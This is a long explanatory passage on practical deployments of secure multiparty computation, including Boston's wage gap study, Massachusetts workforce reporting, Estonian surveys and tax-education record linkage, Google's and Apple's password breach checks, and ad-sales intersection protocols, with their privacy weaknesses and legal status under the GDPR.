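In 2018 the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce used a modified version of the system for its Pacesetters initiative, which encourages large and mid-sized companies to buy more from local minority-owned businesses. During one week in March, nine companies each entered four figures about their purchasing. Lapets and colleagues had held many training and feedback sessions beforehand, but nobody anticipated that a company might have a figure above 4,294,967,295, the largest number the system accepted.

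Raising the limit in the middle of the session was harder than changing a setting, because the other companies had already submitted figures masked under the old limit. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 10, and a company masks its figure of 7 by adding 5. The result is 12, which wraps around to 2. If the arithmetic now wraps around at 100 instead, subtracting the mask gives 2 − 5 = −3, which wraps around to 97 instead of 7. The system has to add 10 back whenever a masked figure has wrapped around, but checking for this requires comparing the masked figure with the mask, and nobody may see both.

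The team solved this by running the conversion as an MPC, using JIFF, a more general program it had written for calculations other than sums. This raised the limit to about 1.1 trillion without exposing the other companies' figures. The team learned only that one company's figure was above the old limit, which anyone could have inferred from its public earnings reports.

The team could fix this problem because the software produced an error. A plausible but wrong figure would have gone into the total unnoticed.

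### What the Boston studies found

About 40 employers took part in the first collection in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. The first published report found that women earned on average 77 cents for every dollar earned by men, according to the City of Boston's *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released*. This raw gap of 23 cents compares all women with all men, whatever their jobs.

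In 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 employers, roughly 16% of the workforce in Greater Boston. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar earned by white men, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gender gap was larger than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated.

Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2025) reported that the gender wage gap fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Boston.com's *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston* (2025) reported that women's pay had hardly changed, and that the gap had narrowed partly because men's pay had fallen and partly because more women had reached senior executive jobs. Over the same two years, the racial wage gap grew from 27 cents to 31.

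These changes are hard to interpret because participation is voluntary and the group of employers may differ between rounds. If a few firms that pay men very well dropped out, men's average pay would fall even if nobody took a pay cut. An analyst with each firm's records could compare only the employers that took part both times. Totals alone do not allow this, although the council could ask for it if the university programmed a separate sum for returning employers.

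The results have still been useful enough for the council to repeat the study for ten years. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the mayor's office drew on them for equity policy, and that each participating company could privately see how it ranked against the others. The ranking gave companies a reason to enter real figures, since false ones would make their own comparison misleading, but nobody checked the entries against payroll records.

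### A state law that asks for a different form

In July 2024 Massachusetts passed the Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act, which requires employers with 100 or more staff in the state to report workforce data. The state chose Boston University to build the platform for analysing the reports. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* presented this as an extension of the Boston study to the whole state, and explained that companies mask their pay totals with huge random numbers before the university's server receives them.

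The methodology in the state's own reports describes a different process, in which employers submit copies of a form they already file with the federal government (Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development, *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report*, 2025; *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report*, 2026). The Massachusetts Municipal Association told its members that employers submit these copies through a website run by the Secretary of State.

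The form for private employers gives the number of staff by sex, race and job category. It contains no pay data, because the federal government stopped asking for them in 2020, so the state cannot calculate a pay gap for these employers. State and local government bodies file another form that includes salaries, but only in bands, and most of their employees are in the top band, which starts at $70,000.

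### Where the state system uses MPC

The forms arrive as PDF files, some handwritten, and the research team has to turn them into numbers before analysing them.

| Stage | What happens | Can people read individual forms? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Employers submit copies of their federal forms through the state website | Yes |
| Extraction | Software reads the PDF files on computers without an internet connection, in a room with controlled access, and staff correct errors | Yes |
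| Analysis | An MPC system counts employees by job, race, sex, industry and employer size | Not from the shares alone |
| Publication | The team adds random noise and publishes tables | No |

In the state system, MPC thus protects the data only during the analysis. In the Boston study, an employer's browser masked the figures before sending them. Employers in the state system hand over readable documents, and employees of the state and the university could in principle look up any company, so MPC would not remove an employer's worry about who would see its data.

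The MPC system is called ORQ (Boston University, *From Data to Policy*, 2025). Baum, Buxbaum and colleagues designed it for complicated database queries, especially those that match records from several tables (*ORQ*, 2025). If two tables have 1,000 records each, a simple protocol reserves space for all one million possible pairs, because the servers must not learn how many records match. Each additional table multiplies that number again. ORQ adds up totals while it matches the records, so the intermediate results stay about as large as the original tables. The state's counts by category are probably much simpler than the queries ORQ was built for.

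ORQ can run on two, three or four servers, and the four-server version has malicious security as long as only one server cheats. Its designers expected different providers to manage the servers. The state reports don't specify which version the team used or mention any organisation besides the university running a server. The team wrote that it configured the software on its own computers. If the team ran all the servers, nobody independent could have stopped it from recombining the shares, and the main protection was the locked room and offline computers. MPC could still have kept someone working on the statistics from browsing the forms, and limited what a thief would get from a single machine.

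The state system handles output leakage more systematically than the original Boston protocol, using differential privacy to add noise to every published count. In 2026 each count for private employers had a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the true number, and each count for public bodies had the same chance of being within 13. Noise of this size can hide one worker or a handful, but it would hide little about a company with 3,000 employees that was alone in a category, so it does not replace requiring a minimum number of employers.

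### What compulsion changes

Employers could refuse to join the Boston study, so the council needed a method that would persuade them. The state does not need to persuade employers because the law lets it demand the forms, and the federal government already has them. MPC may make the state system safer, but the state could have collected the same data without it.

Many employers did not comply, or at least their data did not reach the final tables. In 2025 the state received 3,014 forms from private employers, covering about 816,000 employees, or 40% of the private workforce. In 2026 it received 2,294. The team could not extract data from 332 of these, some of which were illegible or in the wrong format, and another 436 did not cover Massachusetts organisations. The remaining 1,526 covered about 760,000 employees, or 37% of the workforce to which the federal form applies. According to the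 2026 report, the data are neither a census nor a representative sample.

The penalties for not filing seem mild at first. According to Teambridge's *MA EEO data report* (2026), a software vendor's web page, they start with a warning, rise to $500 and then $1,000, and later reach between $7,500 and $25,000. Until 29 October 2026, employers also have two business days to correct a violation.

Compulsion also affects whether the data are true. A company that dislikes its figures can stay out of a voluntary study, which biases the result but leaves it little reason to lie. An employer that is legally required to report has more reason to falsify an embarrassing figure. The Massachusetts law limits this by having employers submit a copy of a federal form, so an employer that wanted to mislead the state would have to send it a different version or deceive both governments. The methodology contains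 no mention of a comparison between the two sets of forms, but an employer could not rule one out.

Because staff can read the forms, they can also check them. The team compared the entries in each private employer's form with the totals of its rows and columns, and corrected any discrepancy of more than 20 people by hand. It estimated that the remaining errors affected at most 15,823 people, about 2% of the total. These checks find copying errors and inconsistent forms, but not false figures that are consistent with each other. Staff could not have made them by hand on masked figures, so the Boston system had to rely on automatic warnings in the employer's browser.

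If Massachusetts starts to collect pay data from private companies, employers will have to hand over the kind of figures that stalled the Boston study. The old objections may then return, and masking the figures in the browser could again help. Boston University described reporting on wage disparities as the heart of the law and still in progress.

### The Estonian survey that stopped needing secrecy

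In 2010, the Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL) decided to collect business figures from its member companies regularly. Members would enter their total return, number of employees, share of exports, labour costs and profit, and the association would quickly publish statistics to help them react to changes in the industry. Because the figures were confidential, the association used MPC.

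Talviste, who worked for Cybernetica, the company that supplied the survey's Sharemind platform, described how the survey worked. Members logged in to the association's website and typed their figures into a form. The browser split each figure into three shares and sent them to servers at three companies, Zone Media, Microlink and Cybernetica. These servers computed over the public internet, whereas those in the beet auction sat in one room. Talviste called the survey the first practical MPC application to compute over the public internet.

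The servers sorted the figures for each indicator separately instead of adding them up. Suppose one company has 500 employees and a profit of 2 million euros, and another has 80 employees and a profit of 3 million. After sorting, the employee list is 500, 80 and the profit list is 3 million, 2 million, so a reader can no longer tell which profit belongs to which company. The team's simple method takes up to 1,225 comparisons of hidden numbers to sort 50 companies on each indicator, whereas the Boston protocol needed none.

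Sorting hides which figures belong to the same company, but not the figures themselves. If the sorted lists went to the association's board as they were, anyone who knew the industry could probably recognise its largest employer at the top of one of them. The board reviewed the results before publishing them to the members.

A more basic weakness was that one person administered all the servers, for lack of resources, even though three companies hosted them. That person could have recombined the shares and read every member's figures. The members therefore relied on the administrator's honesty, much as they would have with an ordinary trusted third party, although nobody had to store the readable figures in one place. All three hosts also belonged to the association, so they might have had a commercial interest in the data.

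The association ran the survey twice in 2011. After that, its board no longer felt it needed the extra privacy and switched to a more open way of collecting the data. Talviste reported no leak or technical failure. His account of the switch is credible because it does not flatter his employer's product.

The Estonian companies probably worried less than the Boston employers because they had less to lose. Profits and staff numbers usually appear in a company's accounts eventually, and a competitor who learns them early gains a modest advantage, whereas pay broken down by gender and race could lead to a lawsuit. The Estonian members also knew one another through the association that collected the figures. Once the board found it could get the data without MPC, it had no reason to keep paying for three servers, even if one person could maintain them.

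## Checking passwords and customer lists against another party's list

MPC can compare two lists and find the entries they share without revealing the rest, a technique called private set intersection (PSI). Google's Chrome browser uses a form of it to check whether criminals already have a user's password.

Criminals trade large collections of stolen usernames and passwords, one of which has 2.2 billion entries. Because people reuse passwords, attackers can break into accounts by trying stolen logins on other sites, which is called credential stuffing. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that 6.9% of stolen logins still worked, even years after the theft.

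A company that collects the same stolen logins could warn their owners, but neither side can safely show the other its data. A user who sends her password to the company gives it to one more party that might lose or misuse it. If the company published its list, anyone could use it to break into accounts.

Firefox and the password manager LastPass avoided this problem by looking up only the username. This told a user that some site had lost data about her, but not whether that data included her current password. Thomas and colleagues wanted to check the exact pair of username and password, so that a warning would give the user a clear reason to change her password.

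Hashing the password is not enough to protect it. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the string alone. But whoever receives the hash can hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match.

### How Password Checkup compares a login

Google released Password Checkup, an optional Chrome extension, in February 2019. Google had collected over 4 billion stolen logins, or 3.36 billion after standardising the usernames and removing duplicates. It used Argon2, a deliberately slow hash function, to hash each username and password together. Each hash takes 256 megabytes of memory and about 0.7 seconds on an ordinary processor.

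Google then sorted the logins into 65,536 buckets by the first 16 bits of the hash. It blinded each hash by raising it to a secret power *b* and stored only the blinded version in the bucket. When a user logs in to a website, the check has four steps.

1. The browser hashes her username and password with Argon2.
2. It raises the hash to its own secret power *a*, which it chooses afresh for each query. It sends Google the result, together with the first 16 bits of the original hash.
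3. Google raises the number it has received to the power *b* and returns it with the whole bucket for those 16 bits.
4. The browser undoes its own power *a*, which leaves the hash raised to the power *b* alone. It then looks for this number in the bucket.

Only the browser learns whether there is a match. An average bucket contained about 51,000 blinded hashes, or 1.5 megabytes. Without the 16 bits, the browser would have had to download the entire list, about 110 gigabytes.

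### Blinding with small numbers

Suppose all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by the prime number 23. A bucket contains three stolen logins with the hashes 3, 6 and 12, and Google's secret power is 5. Since 3⁵ is 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, Google stores 13 instead of 3. In the same way, 6 becomes 2 and 12 becomes 18.

A user's login has the hash 6, and her browser picks the secret power 3. The browser computes 6³ = 216, divides it by 23, and sends Google the remainder, 9. Google raises 9 to the power 5, divides by 23 again, and returns the remainder, 8, along with the bucket's values, 13, 2 and 18.

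The browser now raises 8 to the power 4 and gets 2. This number is in the bucket, so the browser warns the user. If her hash had been 4, the browser would have gotten 12 and found no match.

Raising to the power 4 undoes the power 3 because applying both raises a hash to the power 12, which in this example gives back the original hash. The order of the powers doesn't matter, so the result is the hash raised only to Google's power 5.

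Google cannot work back from 9 to 6, because other hashes could also have produced 9, such as 3 with the power 2 or 12 with the power 6. The user sees 13 and 18 but needs Google's secret power to recover the logins behind them. With numbers this small, she could find the power by trying all ten possibilities. The real system used points on an elliptic curve instead of whole numbers, and Google's secret was 224 bits long, far too long to guess.

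### What the trial found

Between 5 February and 4 March 2019, 667,716 people installed the extension. It checked about 21.2 million logins on more than 746,000 websites, and 316,531 of those logins, or 1.5%, used a stolen username and password. The share was 0.2% on government sites, 0.3% on financial sites and 6.3% on entertainment sites.

Users changed their password after 26% of the warnings and chose to ignore another 26%. For the rest, the extension recorded neither response during the trial. Of the new passwords, 94% were at least as strong as the old ones.

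Thomas and colleagues considered the 1.5% a lower bound because the extension reported a stolen login only once but counted a safe login every time the user repeated it. People who install a security extension may also be more careful than most. The reports from users' browsers contained no user identifiers, so the researchers could not count how many people received a warning. They estimated 47% by assuming that warnings were spread evenly. The study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out that some users would have changed their passwords anyway.

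The typical check took 8.5 seconds, about half of it for hashing, and ran while the user continued browsing. One in ten checks took more than 18 seconds. Each thousand queries cost Google about 19 cents, 94% of it for sending data. Doubling the size of the buckets would have hidden users better but nearly doubled the cost.

### What the prefix gives away

Blinding protects everything except the prefix, the few bits that select the bucket. Other services used no blinding and sent only the prefix. Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-alert service Have I Been Pwned, launched such a check with the internet company Cloudflare in 2018. The user's software hashes her password with a fast hash function and sends the first 20 bits. For every stolen password whose hash begins with those bits, the server returns the rest of the hash, and the software checks whether hers is among them.

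This takes about 32 kilobytes per query instead of a megabyte or more. Anyone could copy the whole list by asking for every bucket, but Hunt offers it as a download anyway. He doesn't think the service needs to prevent copying, so the scheme has to protect only the user.

In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) measured how much the hash prefix sent in a query helps an attacker guess the password. They assumed that the attacker controls the server, knows the username behind the query and can try 1,000 passwords on the user's account before the website locks it. An attacker would normally try the most popular passwords first, but the prefix lets him skip every password whose hash starts differently. Of a million likely passwords, only about one fits any given 20-bit prefix.

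In the simulations, the attacker guessed 71% of the passwords of users who had not appeared in a breach, twelve times as many as without the prefix. Google's blinded protocol was only slightly better, because its prefix also depended on the password. The attacker still guessed 60% of the passwords within 1,000 attempts and 33% within ten.

These are worst cases, since a server may not be able to tell which user sent a query, especially if a website checks many users' passwords at once. But the finding that blinding made little difference is convincing, because the prefix reveals the same kind of information in both systems. Two of the researchers worked for Cloudflare, which had helped to launch a service they were criticising.

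To fix this, both research teams independently proposed computing the prefix from the username alone. The prefix then contains no information about the password, and in the simulations the attacker gained nothing from it. Thomas and colleagues had not used this version in the trial because the browser would have had to compute two slow hashes instead of one.

### What browsers use now

Google built the check into Chrome in December 2019 and adopted the username prefix. Nepper, Nair and colleagues explained in *Better password protections in Chrome* (2019) that a 24-bit prefix narrowed 4 billion records to about 250. The longer prefix makes the download much smaller but identifies the user more closely. Kwong, Wang and colleagues found in *Checking Passwords on Leaky Computers* that Chrome 106, then the latest version, sent 26 bits.

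Thomas and colleagues estimated that there were 3.9 billion usernames in the world. About 60,000 of them would share a 16-bit prefix, but only about 60 would share a 26-bit prefix. Chrome computes the prefix with a fast hash function, so anyone with a list of email addresses can quickly find the ones that match a given prefix. Nepper and colleagues wrote that the username remains anonymous, which seems too strong when only 60 or even 250 usernames share a prefix, especially if Google also sees the user's internet address. The password is much better protected because it leaves the browser only in blinded form.

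The software around the protocol can still leak private data. Kwong and colleagues showed that a malicious program on the user's computer could watch how Chrome's slow hash function used the processor's memory cache. With that information and a list of 14 million common passwords, an attacker could often guess the password on the first try. In a second attack, such a program could help a dishonest server remove the blinding. Google fixed the second flaw and planned to replace the hash function, but left it in place at first because it considered the risk to users minimal.

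Apple's version checks passwords without usernames. Apple's support page *Password Monitoring* explains that each device stores a list of the most commonly leaked passwords and checks those without contacting Apple. For the rest, it sends a 15-bit prefix of the password's hash and uses blinding much as Google does. The prefix depends on the password, but removing the most common passwords evens out the buckets, so the prefix should help an attacker less. The device always checks a fixed number of passwords at a time and adds random ones if the user has too few, which hides how many the user has.

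| Service | What it compares | Prefix sent | Average entries returned | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have I Been Pwned, 2019 | Password | 20 bits, from the password | 480 | No |
| Password Checkup trial, 2019 | Username and password | 16 bits, from both | 51,000 | Yes |
| Chrome 106 | Username and password | 26 bits, from the username | 60 | Yes |
| Apple, 2025 | Password | 15 bits, from the password | 46,000 | Yes |

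Each average is the size of the list divided by the number of buckets. The Chrome 106 average uses Google's 2019 figure of 4 billion logins, and the list has probably grown since.

*Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports that Firefox relied on Have I Been Pwned in 2021, while Microsoft's Password Monitor compared logins under homomorphic encryption but showed Microsoft the full username. Because users ignore some warnings, Chrome can now change a stolen password for desktop users in the United States automatically on supported websites, according to *Optimizations for Automated Password Change*, Google's guide for website developers.

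Password checking is probably the form of MPC that reaches the most people, but it is weak evidence that parties who distrust each other will work together. Google writes the browser and runs the server, so a user who distrusted the company would have to distrust the browser too. The protocol protects her mainly if someone later breaks into Google's servers or an employee misuses the records on them. She also has to trust the list, because a dishonest server could return the wrong part of it and make a stolen password look safe.

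### Measuring sales without swapping customer lists

When two firms compare lists, they may need only totals. An ad seller knows who saw an advertisement, and a shop knows who bought something and how much they spent. The shop wants to know how many people did both and how much they spent in total, to judge whether the advertising was worth the money.

Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, in *On Deploying Secure Computing*, described how Google used MPC for this, with a protocol they called private intersection-sum. They wrote that both firms strongly wanted to keep their data private and could have reasons not to use a trusted third party or a secure enclave. They did not name any partner or describe a failed attempt to exchange lists, so the evidence that cooperation had been blocked is weaker than in the Boston case.

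The protocol uses the same blinding as the password check. The ad seller hashes the identifier of each person who saw the ad, raises each hash to a secret power, shuffles the results and sends them to the shop. The shop raises them to its own secret power, shuffles them again and sends them back. It also sends its customer list, blinded only with the shop's power, and attaches the encrypted amount each customer spent.

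Suppose the ad seller's list has Ana, Ben and Carla, whose hashes are 3, 6 and 12. Its secret power is 3, the shop's is 5, and the arithmetic again wraps around at 23. After both parties apply their powers, the ad seller's list comes back as 8, 12 and 13 in random order. The shop's customers are Ben, Carla and Dov, whose hash is 4.

| Customer | Spent | Shop sends | After the ad seller's power | On the returned list? |
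|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $40 | 2 and an encrypted 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Carla | $25 | 18 and an encrypted 25 | 13 | Yes |
| Dov | $90 | 12 and an encrypted 90 | 3 | No |

The ad seller sees that two entries match, but it can't tell which two people they are because the entries were shuffled. The encryption lets it add the 40 and the 25 without reading either. It sends the encrypted sum to the shop, which decrypts it and learns that two people who saw the ad spent a total of $65.

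Ion and colleagues suggested limiting what the output reveals by removing unusually large purchases, rounding the amounts or adding random noise. In one variant, the ad seller stops before adding anything up if there are too few matches.

Both firms also need to use the same identifier for each person. If Ben saw the ad under one email address and shopped under another, the protocol would not match his records. Ion and colleagues treated linking a person's different identifiers as a separate problem.

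### Why sending data mattered more than computing

On a typical day, each pair of firms ran the protocol about 1,000 times, with around 100,000 entries on each side. One run took about 12 minutes of processor time and 8 megabytes of traffic. At cloud prices, a day's runs cost 84 cents for both firms together, about three quarters of it for communication.

The results went into periodic reports and weren't urgent, so the firms could run the computation cheaply on spare processors at low priority. Sending one gigabyte between their data centres cost as much as eight hours of processor time. Ion and colleagues therefore compared protocols by cost rather than speed. The cheapest protocol cost about a twentieth as much as newer general-purpose methods built on Yao's two-party technique, which sends a lot of data.

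As in Boston, the designers chose the protocol partly because it was simple. Several groups at each firm had to understand and approve it, and others would have to maintain it for years. The designers used well-known cryptography that existing software libraries supported.

The figures come from Google's own staff. By 2020 the system had been in use for several years, so the firms evidently thought the result was worth paying for. It is unclear whether Google still runs it in 2026.

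### Probing a list with invented entries

A particular weakness of comparing lists is that a party can find out whether an entry is on the other party's list by inventing that entry and submitting it. Like any other false input, the invented entry doesn't break the rules, and the protocol correctly reports whether it is on the other list.

In the password check, an attacker can submit a stranger's email address with a guessed password. If the browser reports a match, the attacker has a password that the stranger used somewhere and may use elsewhere. Google made its hash function slow to hinder this guessing. Each guess takes 0.7 seconds on one processor, so testing one password for each of a million people takes about eight days. Testing 1,000 passwords for one person takes 12 minutes, so slow hashing hinders mass theft more than an attack on a chosen victim.

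The attacker also needs Google's help with every guess, because only Google can apply its secret exponent. A company can therefore limit queries. Li and colleagues recommended a limit for each internet address, together with slow hashing. An attacker can get around the limit by using many addresses. Google could not require an account, because the service was meant to work without users identifying themselves.

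The risk to Google's list was modest because Thomas and colleagues used only stolen logins that were already public, so a determined criminal could find the original files instead. The same defences would be weaker for a list that nobody outside the company had seen.

A more helpful check can make it easier to probe the other party's list. Pal and colleagues designed a password check that also warns users whose password resembles a stolen one, since attackers try small variations such as an extra digit. They estimated that if users relied on an exact check, an attacker could still break into 16% of the accounts in a breach within 1,000 guesses. Calculating similarity with general MPC would have taken about 16 seconds per query, so they stored likely variations of each stolen password alongside the original, which kept the response time to about half a second.

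But each variation gives an attacker another chance of a match, which narrows the search for the real password. With 100 variations per password, an attacker could extract 2.8 times as many passwords in 1,000 guesses as from an exact check. The team removed the 10,000 most common passwords and their variations from the list, which brought the attacker's success below the level for existing services. Users with these common passwords should get a warning whether or not the password has leaked. Cloudflare uses the system in its website firewall to alert sites to risky logins.

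Neither slow hashing nor removing common entries would help much in the advertising case, because the firms already know whom they want to ask about. The ad seller could submit one real person and 99,999 invented identifiers. If there were one match, it would know that this person had bought something. The rule about stopping when there are too few matches would not prevent this, because in the published variant the ad seller counts the matches and decides whether to stop.

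The shop could learn even more by entering false amounts. To find out which of four customers saw the ad, it could enter $1, $2, $4 and $8 instead of what they spent. A total of $5 would mean that only the first and third customers saw it. If the ad seller required a minimum number of matches, the shop could meet it by adding people it knew had seen the ad, each with an amount of zero. With 1,000 runs a day, it could check a long list of customers this way.

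A party can also leave entries out of its list. The shop has little reason to do this because it wants an accurate total, but an AI developer comparing its training data with a list of forbidden files would have a reason.

Ion and colleagues chose semi-honest security after weighing the firms' incentives, the trust between them and whether contracts or code audits could enforce compliance. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality* (Miao and Patel, 2020), by Google researchers, later presented a version with malicious security, but invented entries would still be a problem. A shop that falsified its amounts would get wrong sales figures from that run, though it could easily run the protocol again with the real amounts. A contract can forbid falsified inputs, but the other firm receives only blinded identifiers and encrypted amounts, so proving a violation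 would require an auditor with access to the original records.

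## Linking tax and education records held by separate agencies

Government agencies can be in the same position as the ad seller and the shop. Matching their records about the same people would answer a useful question, but the law may forbid the agencies to exchange them. In Estonia, the question was whether students who work while studying graduate late.

Of the students who enrolled in information technology (IT) courses in Estonia between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by December 2012. Universities suspected that companies were hiring students as early as their first year and that the students preferred a wage to a degree. Others thought that the courses had admitted too many people who found the subject hard. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians used MPC to investigate. All six authors worked for Cybernetica, whose Sharemind platform the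 study used.

A survey would have been expensive, and students who were ashamed of their results might have answered unreliably. But the state already had social tax records at the Tax and Customs Board, which showed who had worked in which month and for what kind of company, and records at the Ministry of Education and Research of when each student had enrolled, graduated or quit.

The ministry could give its records to a researcher under a non-disclosure agreement, but the tax board could not, because the Taxation Act names the few organisations that may receive personal tax data. The tax board released incomes only for groups of at least three people with similar characteristics. The researcher would send it a list of groups, and it would fill in each group's incomes in scrambled order, leaving the incomes blank for groups of fewer than three.

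This procedure removes people with unusual records. In a 2014 trial that Bogdanov (2015) described in a conference talk, it excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of doctoral students. The statisticians later used it for a full comparison study and lost 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group. The data owners had at first wanted to apply the same rule to the tax data, which would have removed 84% to 97%. Secrecy law therefore allowed some research but prevented an accurate study of all students.

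### Who supplied the data and who ran the servers

The Estonian study linking tax and education records used three servers, each run by a different organisation in its own data centre: the Estonian Information System Authority, the Ministry of Finance's IT centre and Cybernetica. The education ministry and the tax board split every value into three shares before it left their premises. The Estonian Center for Applied Research (CentAR) sent queries to the servers and received only the results. In the 2011 Estonian industry survey, by contrast, one administrator had run all three servers.

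The finance ministry's IT centre already handled the tax board's data, so the tax side controlled one of the servers. It could block a query by switching its server off, because the others could not continue without it. The education ministry had no server, but it signed a contract in which the three hosts promised to compute only the permitted functions, not to collude, and to delete the data on an agreed date. The Estonian system had only semi-honest security, so the contract also had to discourage the hosts from tampering with the protocol. The Boston wage team later recommended this kind of non-collusion agreement.

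The education ministry sent the students' identity numbers to the tax board directly, outside MPC, so that the board would enter tax records only for them. This revealed to the tax board who was in the study. Selecting the students under MPC would have avoided this, but the tax board would have had to enter every taxpayer's payments, and the team already found the project challenging enough.

### Matching records that nobody can read

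The tax data had one record per income source per month, so a student with two jobs had two records a month. The servers had to add up the income in each student's records for a month without learning whose they were. Suppose there are three records for March 2012, which the servers hold only as shares.

| Row after shuffling | Hidden person | Hidden payment in euros | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|
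| 1 | Liis | 600 | 5,208 |
| 2 | Marko | 700 | 9,417 |
| 3 | Liis | 250 | 5,208 |

The servers first shuffle the rows so that none of them knows which row came from where. They then jointly encrypt each person's identity number together with the month and publish the resulting codes. The same person and month always produce the same code, so the servers can see that rows 1 and 3 belong together. They add their shares of the two payments to get shares of 850, Liis's income for the month.

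The codes reveal to the servers how many records each person has, although the shuffling prevents the servers from connecting these counts to the original tables. Adding dummy rows would have hidden the counts. The servers used the same procedure to combine each student's education records, and a similar method to link the education and tax tables.

The statisticians also needed to compare students by year of study, but the incomes were stored by calendar year. The first-year income of a student who enrolled in 2010 was three columns after that of a student who enrolled in 2007. To align them, the servers shifted each student's incomes by a hidden number of columns. Because the students' lengths of study were hidden from the servers, every student needed as many columns as the longest possible course of study, and most of the columns were empty.

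### Sixteen days of computing

The agencies entered 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records in March 2015. Talviste gave figures of about 200,000 and 16 million while the analysis was still under way, but the later paper supersedes them. Preparing the data took 384 hours and 35 minutes, or about 16 days. An earlier test on invented data had taken only 60 hours, even with more records of both kinds.

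| Step | Test, local network | Real data, internet |
|---|---|---|
| Combining education records | 25 min | 2 h |
| Adding up monthly incomes | 18 h 10 min | 221 h 55 min |
| Averaging incomes by year | 1 h 55 min | 15 h 14 min |
| Linking the two tables | 32 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Arranging incomes by year of study | 39 h 3 min | 141 h 11 min |

The difference came mainly from the network. The servers were in separate data centres, and the program processed many small groups one after another, so it spent much of its time waiting for messages. Bogdanov and colleagues believed that processing more groups at once could make the two slowest steps up to ten times faster.

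The 16 days of computing were spread over more than three months. CentAR's home-type internet connection often dropped during long calculations, and the servers then refused new connections. The hosts had to restart the servers about 25 times, and each restart could take a working day because three organisations had to act.

Mistakes also caused delays. When the program added two kinds of income and one of them was blank, it treated the sum as blank too, so most students appeared to have earned nothing. Correcting this and repeating the calculations took about six days. An analyst then used the old version of the program by accident, which added another eight days. Another analyst's error mixed up the codes for students who had quit, graduated or were still enrolled. The resulting graphs looked plausible, and by the time the team noticed the error, it was too late to repeat all the calculations.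 The hosts shut down their servers as agreed and deleted the shares by 1 July 2015, so some graphs were left out of the final report.

As in Boston, hidden data made errors harder to spot. The team proposed publishing a few harmless totals along the way so analysts could notice errors earlier.

### What the students' records showed

Only about 20% of the IT students graduated within the period studied. Among bachelor's students who enrolled between 2006 and 2008, on-time graduation rates differed nearly twofold between IT and other subjects. But IT students did not work more than others during their bachelor's degrees. On average, about 60% of all students worked, and most IT students with jobs worked outside the IT sector. In the final year of bachelor's and applied courses, 30% of IT students worked for IT companies. At master's level the figure was 50%, and IT students worked more than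 students of other subjects.

These results make it unlikely that jobs alone explain why IT students finished their bachelor's degrees late more often than others. They don't show whether a student with a job is less likely to graduate on time than a similar student without one. A logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the probability of an outcome, would have been a natural way to test this. The team wrote a procedure for running one on shares but had no time to use it, so it published only counts, percentages and medians.

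The comparison study's estimates of how many students worked differed from the MPC results by between 4% and 13%. MPC's extra accuracy is a real improvement, but the less accurate estimates might have been enough for a reader who only wanted to know whether IT students worked more than others. The project was a one-off paid for with research money, and there is no sign that the two agencies continued to link their records this way.

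### The regulator's reply

Estonian state systems treat individuals' tax data as sensitive, so the project had to apply to the Data Protection Inspectorate for permission. The application described the data, the organisations and the security measures, and included a memo on secret sharing. The inspectorate asked for a meeting. On 27 January 2014 it replied that the project, as described, would not process personal data and so needed no permission.

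The inspectorate based its conclusion on the plan to keep the data encrypted throughout the analysis and release only statistical summaries. Lawyers at the University of Göttingen later reached the same conclusion about this study but warned that it could not serve as a general rule. Each new study would need a check that nobody could make the servers publish information about individuals.

The inspectorate's reply was not enough to release the tax data, because the tax board had its own duty of secrecy. The finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code and tested what an analyst could learn through queries. It had no cryptographers who could judge the protocols, so it relied on other researchers' reviews. The tax board's internal control department agreed only after the parties had prepared the contracts and completed tests on invented data. The real data arrived more than a year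 after the inspectorate's reply.

### Are secret shares personal data in the EU?

The Estonian decision predates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR covers information about anyone who can be identified by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. The legal question is whether a single share counts as personal data when combining it with the right other shares would recreate the record.

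Sources disagree on whether secret shares are personal data. The United Nations handbook reports that PRACTICE, an EU research project, found that the Estonian precedent could stand under the GDPR. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2020) argues that a share is not personal data for an organisation that has no lawful access to the rest. Roseman Labs' *Am I legally allowed to use sensitive data?* argues that shares remain personal data because a majority of the parties could collude and reconstruct the original. Roseman Labs' caution is more credible because it sells MPC and would benefit from a looser rule.

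In September 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided a related case, EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling the people who wrote them. Pseudonymised data have codes or similar substitutes in place of names, and somebody else holds the information that links these to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, decided that Deloitte had received personal data.

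According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But the Single Resolution Board's (SRB's) duty to inform people began when it collected their comments, and depended on whether the SRB could identify them, not on whether Deloitte, the recipient, could. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

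This gives the Estonian reasoning some support, since a host with one share cannot identify anybody alone. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes the judgment as treating the risk of identification as insignificant if identification is "prohibited by law or impossible in practice". Hosts could argue that a ban on collusion meets this test. However, the case concerned readable comments that one organisation sent to another. The organisations that compute on shares can also combine them, and a contract forbidding this is weaker than a law.

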